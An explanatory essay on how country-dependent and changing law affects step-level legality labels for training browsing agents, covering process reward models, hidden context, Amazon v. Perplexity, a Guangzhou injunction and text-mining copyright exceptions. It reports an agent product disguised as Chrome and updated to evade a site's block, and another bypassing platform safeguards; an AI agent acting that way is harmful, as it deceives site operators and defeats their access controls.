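# How the legality of a browsing step varies by country, and what this does to step-level reward labels

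## What a step label is and why place changes it

A browsing agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that uses the web on a person's behalf. It searches, opens pages, clicks buttons, copies text and fills in forms until it can report a result. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded behaviour. Some developers give one reward at the end of a task, while others give one for each step. A developer who wants a law-abiding agent could base part of the step reward on whether the step was lawful, but the same search, login or copied paragraph can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, so somebody has to decide whose law counts. The labeller might apply one country's law everywhere, apply the strictest law on a list, reward the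 agent for flagging its doubts, or write the relevant places into each task and judge by the law that applies given those places. The agent learns something different under each approach.

### From a step to a reward

Suppose a user in Canada asks an agent who led the restoration of an old railway bridge in Portugal and how the press judged the work. The agent searches for the bridge, opens a newspaper article from the results, and copies it into a working file to compare it with others. It finds the chief engineer's name in the article, searches for her, and notes her employer and career. It then signs in to the user's newspaper subscription to read an older article, and writes its summary.

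Each of these actions is a step, and a step label is a judgement on one of them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) defines a search agent's step more fully, as a thought, a tool call and the observation the tool returns. Its agent took an average of 17.7 turns on 50 of the training questions, and standard training would give each whole run one reward, mostly for whether the final answer was right. Such a reward cannot show which step went wrong. Lawfulness is another reason to score steps, because the summary of the bridge's restoration can be accurate whether or not the agent was entitled to use the subscription, and a reward for the answer does not distinguish the two cases.

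People rarely label every step an agent takes in training, because there are too many. They label a sample, and developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual scale: +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. The label applies to the step itself and need not indicate whether the agent is on the right path overall. Applied to legality, the scale would use +1 for lawful steps and −1 for unlawful ones, and 0 could cover steps of no legal interest, such as scrolling.

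The score then changes the agent through its policy, the learned rule by which it chooses an action from what it can observe. In the policy-gradient methods that Lambert sets out, the change in the model's parameters θ has the form

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely, and Ψ is a number for how good the action turned out to be. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely next time and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. The step label enters only through Ψ. In practice *s* can hold no more than the agent had in front of it when it acted.

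### Web-Shepherd's checklist

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first reward model trained specifically to evaluate web navigation. Human annotators wrote tasks for real websites and demonstrated how to complete them. At each step, the team also sampled five candidate actions from a range of models. They kept the ones that differed from the annotator's action and passed filtering rules, and labeled these as rejected. The resulting dataset has about 40,000 step-level preference pairs.

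To score a step, Web-Shepherd first turns the user's instruction into a checklist, typically of three to five subgoals. Then, for a given page and action, it writes short feedback and judges each item as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the step's score is the average over all items. If the bridge task had four items, and opening the article was judged "Yes" on one, "In Progress" on another and "No" on the other two, each with probability 1, the step would score (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

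Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on a benchmark where it had to rank an expert's action above four rejected ones. The larger version, with eight billion parameters, ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85.0% of the task runs from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to do the same ranking, did so in 5.0% of the runs, or 15.0% when given a checklist. They also had Web-Shepherd choose among five candidate actions at each step of 165 live tasks. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 23.64% to 34.55%, and that of the stronger GPT-4o from 31.52% to 39.39%.

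Newer models have since overtaken Web-Shepherd. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o averages 46.11% success when their reward model picks the actions, against 40.65% with Web-Shepherd. A more important limit here is that Kim and colleagues left the use of their scores as a reinforcement learning signal to future work, so their results concern picking good actions at run time and are not evidence of what a policy would learn from the scores.

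### What current step rewards measure

Web-Shepherd rewards progress through a task, and most similar methods reward something close to that. Wen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *SmartSearch*, score each search query on whether it brings up new documents, whether the answer requires it and whether the results contain what the agent was looking for. *ABSeeker* (2026) starts every step at 1.0 and adjusts from there. A step that found a correct clue received 1.8, and one that abandoned good evidence for a wrong candidate received 0.2. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a prompt to score whether the agent executed the action properly and whether the action served the right subgoal. *ARBOR* (2026) lists information gain, path coverage and retrieval cost in its overview of the field, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) mentions faithfulness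 and efficiency.

These lists do not include lawfulness, and some of the criteria would hide an unlawful step. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate a computer, uses human labels in which a step is wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step relies on its wrong output. Missing a warning therefore counts as correct if the agent recovers. By the same reasoning, copying an article without the right to do so would count as correct if the agent used the copy to write a good summary.

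Safety categories do not capture differences in legality between countries either. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) sorts browsing actions into safe and destructive ones by whether the agent can undo them. One of its tests uses network traffic. Requests that only retrieve data are typically harmless, while requests that send or delete data suggest a lasting change on the server. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from placing an order by accident, but it classes retrieving a page as safe, even though the legality of doing so can depend on the country.

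The closest thing to a legality reward in this literature is a system that scores texts. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system for a Canadian and Quebec context that gives a text a compliance score between 0 and 1 and starts a correction process at 0.80 or below. If the model classifies the information as insufficient, it returns no score. The designers fixed the place before scoring began, which a labeller of browsing steps often cannot do. None of the published designs above includes a step reward for legality, though one may well exist elsewhere, if not in print then in a company's internal training.

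### Which country's law

In law, a connecting factor is a fact that ties an event to a country's law. An ordinary browsing step has several, and they may point to different countries. The user may be in one country and the computer running the agent in another, since most agents run in data centres. The website's server may be in a third. The page may describe a person who lives in a fourth, and someone may have first published or collected the information in a fifth.

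Each of these facts gives some country a plausible claim to apply its law. The user's home country has an obvious interest because the user gave the instruction and will receive the result. Copying a page creates a copy on the agent's machine, so the law of the place where the machine is located may apply. Signing in to a website gives access to a server, and the server's location may matter for rules on unauthorised access. The privacy rules of the country of the person described may also apply, and rights in a text or a database may depend on where it came from. The weight of each factor varies by area of law and by country.

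The table shows how the factors could fall out for the bridge task, together with what the agent could find out about each.

| Connecting factor | In the bridge task | What the agent can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the user | Canada | Nothing, unless the user or the developer's instructions mention it |
| Location of the agent's computer | United States | Little, although some websites adapt their pages to it |
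| Location of the website's server | Ireland | Little; a web address need not match the server's country |
| Location of the person described | Brazil | Sometimes a line in the article or a profile |
| Origin of the data | Portugal | Often a dateline or a publisher's notice |

To label a step in this task, a labeller has to decide which law applies, which the connecting factors help determine, and whether that law permits the step. A labeller who knows Portuguese copyright law thoroughly can still produce a wrong label if Portuguese law did not govern the copying, and one who identifies the right country can misread its statute. Misreading one rule produces wrong labels for one kind of step in one country, whereas a mistake about which law applies can produce wrong labels in every task with the same combination of places.

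Each country decides how far its laws reach, so the laws of two countries can apply to the same step, with one permitting it and the other forbidding it. A "lawful" label is therefore incomplete unless it names the country whose law it refers to. A "correct" label on a search query doesn't need to name a country, because a query that finds the engineer's employer finds it wherever the user is.

### When the agent cannot see the place

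Training problems arise when the labeller knows the place but the agent lacks that information. Dihan and colleagues describe a web agent as having access to the current page's content and address, but no direct access to hidden state on the server. Process reward models can lack the same information. The one Peng and colleagues describe receives the instruction, a text version of the page, the history of actions and the web address. None of these inputs has to contain the user's country or the location of the agent's computer.

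Two copies of the bridge task can have identical instructions and pages but fall under different laws. Copying the article is labelled +1 where the law permits it and −1 where the law forbids it. The policy receives the same input in both cases, so it must give copying the same probability. Training on one label raises that probability, and training on the other lowers it. Because the input doesn't show which law applies, the labels look inconsistent, as if an annotator had made a mistake, even though both are correct.

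*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the labels but never reaches the model that learns from them. The paper proves that a model trained by least-squares regression on numerical scores converges to the average score over the hidden contexts. For a step label, this is an average over countries, weighted by how often each arrangement of places occurs in the training tasks. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less to everyone. Similarly, if most training tasks come from places where a step is lawful, the model learns the behaviour suited to those places and applies it in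 the others too.

More careful checking can reduce ordinary labelling errors. When Peng and colleagues checked 100 pairs from an earlier dataset for web agents, they found that 30 of the supposedly inferior actions were valid alternatives. In their own data the figure was 12. Such checking doesn't help when labels differ because the law differs, and it may do harm. Peng and colleagues discard a pair if a strong model contradicts the label in all five attempts. If the model isn't told which country a label applies to and defaults to the law of a familiar one, this check could discard correct labels from other countries.

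The input usually contains some hint of the user's country. A page in Portuguese at an address ending in .pt hints at Portugal, and a model can learn to use such a hint wherever it helps predict the reward. But hints can mislead, because Brazilians also write in Portuguese, and a newspaper's address doesn't show where the user is. To help diagnose missing information, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a model that estimates a distribution of scores for each action instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign that the input may be missing something relevant, but it doesn't show that the missing information is the country.

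If the policy cannot tell the countries apart, it can learn only one rule for all of them. It could take the step at random, say in seven tasks out of ten, but its choice would be unrelated to whether the step is lawful. A random mixture never earns more reward on average than the best action in it, so training on reward tends towards a single action for every country.

### A numerical example

A small example lets us calculate which action that is. Every task contains the same kind of step, such as copying an article into a working file, and the step is unlawful in 30% of the tasks. The agent can take the step, skip it, or flag it. Flagging means stopping before the step, explaining why its legality is in doubt, and asking or handing the decision over. The agent's reward is as follows.

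| Agent's action | If the step is lawful | If the step is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Take the step | +1 | −2 |
| Skip the step | 0 | 0 |
| Flag the step | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These numbers are all illustrative, and the 30% does not estimate how often any real step breaks the law. Benchmarks that score agents on other matters use broadly similar schemes. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, penalizes a leak of personal information far more than a cosmetic slip, so that an agent cannot make up for the leak by completing many routine tasks. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) gives 0.8 of full credit to an agent that refers a risky order to a human when the best decision was to refuse it.

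Let *p* be the chance that the step is unlawful, given everything the agent can observe. Taking the step earns +1 with probability 1 − *p* and −2 with probability *p*, so its expected reward is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−2) = 1 − 3*p*

An agent with no information about the place faces *p* = 0.3 in every task, and taking the step earns it 0.1 on average. The expected reward falls to zero at *p* = 1/3. If the agent knew the place and the law there was clear, *p* would be 0 in some tasks, where taking the step would earn +1, and 1 in the others, where it would earn −2.

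The formula assumes that the agent learns from the sizes of the rewards. Many reward models instead learn from comparisons, in which a labeller or another model indicates only which of two actions is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method of learning from comparisons ranks actions by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average probability of beating the alternatives. If the only options are taking the step and skipping it, taking it wins whenever the step is lawful, which is a share 1 − *p* of tasks. Taking the step therefore ranks first whenever *p* is below one half, but its expected reward is positive only when *p* is below one third. At *p* = 0.4, taking the step wins 60% of comparisons even though its average reward is −0.2, because comparisons do not record how much worse the unlawful step was. The worked example uses numerical rewards so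 that the penalty of −2 counts in full.

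## Acting inside a user's account: Amazon v. Perplexity and a Chinese injunction

The worked example assumed a value for the chance that a step is unlawful. For a real step, a labeller has to estimate that chance from statutes and court rulings, which can change while the training data is still in use. For example, a user might sign in to a shopping account and ask an agent to find a kettle and put it in the basket. The user agrees to the agent's click, but the company that runs the shop has made clear that it doesn't want the agent there. In 2026, American courts considered almost exactly this step in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company that makes a browser called Comet. A Chinese court dealt with a less similar case that year under a different kind of law.

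### "Access" and "without authorization"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it prohibits intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorization or beyond the authorization one has. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. A violation can be a crime, and a company can also sue under the Act if it suffers certain kinds of damage.

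A labeller applying the statute to the click has to decide who accessed Amazon's computers, and whether the account holder's permission or Amazon's is the one that matters. Recent rulings have narrowed the statute without settling either question. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that scraping publicly available data is not access without authorization. A shopping account fits neither case well, because its password keeps the public out but the user is allowed in.

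The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and caused messages to be sent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because the users' consent could not replace Facebook's once Facebook had refused. Ropes & Gray points out that the court focused on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook's servers. That assumption became the deciding issue in the Amazon case ten years later.

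### From Amazon's first objection to the March injunction

Comet has an optional AI feature called the Assistant. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes the appeals court's description of how it works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser view and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then carries out the click, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

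Before Comet was on the market, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would have no authorization to interact with its store, according to Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string, the text by which a browser identifies itself to a website, which would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released a software update that got around the block. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

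Amazon mainly argued that a shop may decide who enters its private areas, and it compared Perplexity to an intruder in its complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). In another passage, reproduced on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon said that its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and that this protects customers' data and Amazon's right to know who is using its servers. Amazon therefore objected to both the lack of permission and the disguise. A labeller could judge these differently, because an agent that identifies itself but clicks without permission has disobeyed the site without deceiving it.

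On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). Her finding closely follows *Power Ventures*, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes her order as the first to extend that framework to AI agents.

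The March order was a preliminary injunction, which depends on a prediction of who is likely to win, so it did not finally decide that the click was unlawful. It also never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold on 17 March during Perplexity's appeal. From then until August, no order prohibited the click, although the only court to have ruled on the question considered it probably unlawful.

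### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On appeal, Perplexity argued that its users, not the company, accessed Amazon. Amazon replied that the users were merely intermediaries between Perplexity and the store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. This reply has some force, since Perplexity's servers work out the navigation and the user may not choose a single click. The digital rights group EFF sided with Perplexity, arguing that users operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute also sided with Perplexity, joining the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief. The institute argues that computer crime laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. It is also concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms and may need such tools.

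IAPP's article also argues that Amazon's claims cannot survive *Van Buren*, because the CFAA was not designed for violations that are essentially about contractual obligations. On this view, Perplexity should win the dispute over authorization even if it did access the site.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August on different grounds. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, the court wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The person accessing Amazon therefore had to be either the user or Perplexity. The court concluded that it was the user, because the user's browser sent the requests to Amazon and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. Since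 Perplexity had not accessed the site, the judges did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's permission.

The court could therefore distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it, because the earlier decision had assumed access. The court also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. Ropes & Gray explain that the Assistant is more active than that extension, but in both cases the developer's servers do not communicate with the website's.

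The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute's reach in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's theory might expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser. They reached the same result under California's law. McCarthy notes that this law is broader than the CFAA, but the court held that it also depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access. The court also considered the practical effects of an injunction and said it "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

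The decision follows the wording of the statute, but it makes liability depend on the route data takes through a network, which a user would not notice. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and streamed the picture to the user's screen, the user could give the same instruction and see the same pages and the same click, but Perplexity's machine, rather than the user's, would contact Amazon.

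### Agents that run on the provider's computers

The Ninth Circuit confined its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to the record before it, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Ropes & Gray conclude that the result may be different if the agent communicates with another company's servers without the user's device in between. *Power Ventures* is still good law and the closest precedent for such a design. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under the CFAA. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country are free to disagree with its ruling.

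Even within the United States, it therefore matters to a labeller whether the computer that contacts the website belongs to the user or to the agent's provider. The agent in the bridge task signs in to a newspaper subscription from a data centre, so the August reasoning does not protect its developer, even though the user has paid for the subscription and asked the agent to use it.

As with the user's country, the policy may be unable to observe whether the browser is running on a laptop or in a data centre, since a screenshot can look the same from both. Developers often train browsing agents on their own machines and later deploy them in users' browsers, so a label can be right for the training run but wrong for the product, or the reverse. The labeller has to know which of the two the label is for.

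The ruling also leaves open whether the click is lawful for the user. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA or other claims against Perplexity's users. The judges' worry about criminal liability for users suggests that they would resist such CFAA claims. But they stated in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. A user may breach that contract if their agent clicks where the terms forbid it, so a step label has to make clear whether it concerns the user's legal position or the developer's.

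### The amended complaint and the iPhone claims

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continued in the district court, where Judge Chesney had already set a trial for 27 September 2027, according to Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026).

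On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relied more on contract law than on hacking law, and accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what its own servers were doing. The accusation concerns the fact that decided the appeal. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had been contacting its site, the August reasoning would no longer apply to those contacts.

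Contract law can still give a platform a strong claim. Although hiQ won its CFAA argument against LinkedIn on appeal, the district court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles. Ropes & Gray report that the case ended in a consent judgment, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A labeller who counts only violations of statutes as unlawful would probably give hiQ's scraping of public pages a positive label, while one who also counts breaches of contract would give it a negative label. The developer has to decide whether breaches of contract count before labelling starts, because otherwise individual labellers will decide differently.

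Amazon had meanwhile blocked another shopping agent, Meta's Muse. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to the store began to see a popup that read in part, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Because the popup puts the site's objection on the page, where the agent can observe it, a policy can learn to behave differently when such a notice appears.

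Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, concerning Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. Such a claim avoids the obstacle that defeated Amazon in August, since an employee who opens Amazon's site is plainly a person and acts for Perplexity. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had trimmed the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

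These claims probably survived for a technical reason, although this is an inference from the earlier ruling and not the judge's stated reason. If the iPhone and iPad version uses Perplexity's servers to load Amazon's pages, the company's machines contact Amazon directly, and the August ruling in Perplexity's favor depended on their not doing so. The timing also supports this explanation. Comet came out in summer 2025 and reached phones about a year later, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. The evidence behind the March injunction was therefore probably about the desktop browser, and the Ninth Circuit had limited its holding to that evidence. The new ruling does not establish that the Assistant breaks the law on an iPhone, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

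### The Guangzhou order and the Doubao phone

China's best-known dispute over such agents began in early December 2025, when ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a smartphone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, writes that the agent could see the whole screen and the content of every app, and could tap as if it were the user. The newspaper Chongqing Shangbao reports in *AI手机一上线，大厂集体“掀桌子* (2025) that ZTE had passed its system-level permissions on to ByteDance. In videos by early testers, the assistant compared prices by opening one shopping app after another, then ordered from the cheapest.

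Within days, several of China's largest apps blocked the phone, including the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and the messaging app WeChat. WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls. Sacks describes real grounds for concern. Banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud harder to detect, and one user found that a bank balance on the phone also appeared on other devices signed in to Doubao. Defenders of the phone replied that the platforms were protecting their traffic and market position. Both explanations may be true, and both may also apply to Amazon, which has commercial reasons to want customers to see its shopping pages. When Sacks visited Beijing shortly after the launch, people in the industry told her that regulators were watching the phone in use before deciding how to intervene.

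The Guangzhou Internet Court then held a public hearing and ordered a developer to stop developing and operating its AI agent immediately, according to MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (7 May 2026). The agent had allegedly used operating-system-level controls to bypass a platform's safeguards. The Doubao phone shows what such controls make possible, but its dispute with the apps isn't evidence of what the Guangzhou court found.

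The order is a behaviour preservation injunction, by which a Chinese court requires a party to do something or refrain from it before final judgment. In competition cases, courts generally consider how strong the claim appears, whether the applicant would otherwise suffer harm that is hard to repair, how that harm compares with the burden on the other side, and the public interest. The underlying claim was for unfair competition. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses from using technical means to obstruct or disrupt online services that others lawfully provide, and this is the most likely basis for a claim about bypassed safeguards. That test does not include whether a "person" has "accessed" a computer, so an argument that the user did the clicking would carry less weight than it did in California.

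### How far the two cases can be compared

The two cases differ in too many ways to support the summary that China forbids the click and the United States allows it.

| | Amazon v. Perplexity | Guangzhou case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's design | Feature of a browser on the user's computer | Program that used operating-system controls |
| Main complaint | Unauthorized entry into accounts, with the agent disguised as Chrome | Circumvention of a platform's safeguards |
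| Law | Anti-hacking statutes, with contract claims added later | Unfair competition |
| What the order covered | Perplexity's access to Amazon's store | All development and operation of the agent |
| Status | Order vacated; trial set for September 2027 | Interim order as of May 2026 |

The agents' designs may partly explain the different outcomes. An agent that controls the operating system can reach every app on the phone, whereas the Assistant works inside one browser, and a Chinese court might treat it more leniently. The American ruling concerned only hacking statutes. Ropes & Gray note that a breach of a site's terms can still support claims for breach of contract, interference with property or unfair competition. A California court might also stop the agent if it heard the Guangzhou facts under unfair competition law.

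The order in Guangzhou applies to a whole program, so it does not determine which of the agent's taps were unlawful. A labeller who relies on it has to decide whether every step by such an agent counts as unlawful or only the steps that bypass a safeguard. Opening a weather app with the same program would be hard to call unfair competition. Based on the two cases, a cautious labeller would mark the click as probably unlawful in China when an agent with operating-system control bypasses a shop's safeguards to make it, and as uncertain there when a browser assistant makes it.

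### An April label in September

Suppose a careful labeller in San Francisco judged the kettle click in April 2026. The March injunction was on hold, but it was the only ruling on such an agent, and it was consistent with *Power Ventures*. The labeller might have entered −1 with this note: "United States, CFAA. The site refused permission, and the user's consent does not replace it." By mid-September the same labeller would probably have entered +1 for an agent like the desktop version of Comet, at least if the label covered only the developer's liability under hacking law.

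| Date of label | Latest ruling | User's own browser contacts Amazon | Provider's servers contact Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Injunction granted on 9 March, on hold from 17 March | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Mid-September 2026 | Injunction vacated on 4 August, rehearing refused on 10 September | Probably no hacking violation by the developer; possible breach of terms | Unsettled, with *Power Ventures* pointing towards unlawful |
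| December 2026 | Claims about iPhones and iPads allowed to proceed | As in September | Unsettled; possibly the issue in the iPhone and iPad claims |

The April note would be hard to correct. Its unstated assumption that the agent's developer was accessing the site had changed, although the Ninth Circuit did not reject the note's statement about the user's consent. The note does not record whose computer sent the request, because in April nobody had reason to write it down. To relabel the step, the developer would have to check the logs of the original run, if they still exist.

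Outdated labels can affect training in the same way as labels from an unseen country. Suppose 400 examples of this click still carry the April label and 600 carry a plain "lawful" label from September. By the worked example's formula, 1 − 3*p*, with *p* now the share of outdated labels, clicking earns −0.2 on average. An agent that can click or skip would learn to skip, although a labeller in September would have called all 1,000 clicks lawful. The agent would learn the current rule only if fewer than a third of the labels were outdated. Adding the date to the agent's input would let it separate the two groups, but an agent trained only on April examples could not have foreseen the August ruling.

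A new ruling and a new statute also affect old labels differently. American courts generally treat a ruling as stating what a statute already meant, so the August decision also bears on clicks made in April. A new statute usually applies only from the day it takes effect. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2026, the AI AGENT Act, that would create a federal framework for consumer agents. If Congress passed such a law and it changed the rules on access, identical clicks made before and after it took effect could correctly receive labels with opposite signs. A useful label therefore needs the date of the step and the date of the latest ruling the labeller considered.

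Correcting the stored labels would not change models that had already been trained. A process reward model trained on April's labels would keep giving the click a low score until the developer retrained it, and a policy trained on those scores would keep avoiding the click until it was trained further. The developer would have to decide whether one kind of click justifies the cost of another training run.

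## Copying a page for analysis: Europe, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States

Amazon objected to an agent entering its customers' accounts. Copyright law can also restrict what an agent does with pages that are open to everyone, such as a newspaper's free articles. Suppose the user in the bridge task now wants to know how the press covers restorations in general, and how often articles mention delays, rising costs or the chief engineer. The agent finds 400 articles that anyone can read for free, saves the full text of each, and runs a program to count these mentions and compare the coverage.

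The counts raise little difficulty, because copyright protects how an article is written, not the facts it reports. Saving the articles raises more, because each saved file is a copy and the copyright owner normally controls copying. Many countries have therefore created exceptions for computer analysis. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) calls such analysis text and data mining, and defines it as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information, such as patterns, trends and correlations, from digital text and data. Counting terms in 400 articles fits that definition. Whether the agent may make copies for this analysis depends on the country, and in some countries also on who the user is and whether the newspaper has objected.

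### What the statutes permit

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and public libraries, copy works they have lawful access to and mine them for scientific research. An organisation doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Websites cannot opt out of Article 3, and contract terms that contradict it are unenforceable.

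Everyone else in the EU has to rely on Article 4, which permits mining for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *The New Copyright Directive*, 2019). Users may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires.

Britain left the EU without adopting either article. Its own exception is section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, *Copies for text and data analysis for non-commercial research*. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research, and must acknowledge the source where practical. The exception depends on the purpose of the research, not the institution, so a hobbyist could qualify while a university scientist doing paid consultancy might not. The University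 of Sheffield's guidance for researchers, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, rules out any purpose that is directly or indirectly profit-making.

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception closer to Article 4, which would have let companies mine works unless the owner had reserved the rights. Musicians, writers and newspapers strongly opposed it, and the government's March 2026 report no longer named a preferred option. The official online text of *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 29A* lists no outstanding changes, so a company in Britain still has no general exception that would cover the 400 articles.

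Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits any use of a work, to the extent necessary, for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings the work expresses or letting others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and companies can rely on the exception as freely as universities. It doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

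The purpose of the copying therefore matters in Japan from the start. If the agent saves the articles only to count terms, nobody enjoys the writing. If it also saves them to show the user the best passages, Article 30-4 does not cover that second purpose, and the copying would need another exception or a licence.

Singapore also allows commercial analysis, but section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 attaches more conditions, which Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore* describes. The user must have lawful access to the original, make the copy for computational data analysis, and use it for nothing else. They may share the copy only so that others can verify the results or collaborate on related research. Ratmelia (2022), a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains in a guide for researchers that contracts cannot exclude this exception.

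A site's terms can still matter in Singapore because they affect whether access was lawful. In Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer*, the chief legal counsel of the country's intellectual property office says users may not get around a paywall or enter a database in breach of its terms of use. Breaking a term about who may enter can remove the protection of section 244, but a term that forbids analysis has no effect. A ban on all bots restricts both entry and analysis, so a labeller could reasonably classify it as either kind of term.

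The United States has no statute specifically on data mining. Courts apply fair use, a general defence. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York held that scanning millions of whole books to make them searchable was fair use. The Google project also let researchers count how often words appeared over time, which is close to what the agent does with its 400 articles.

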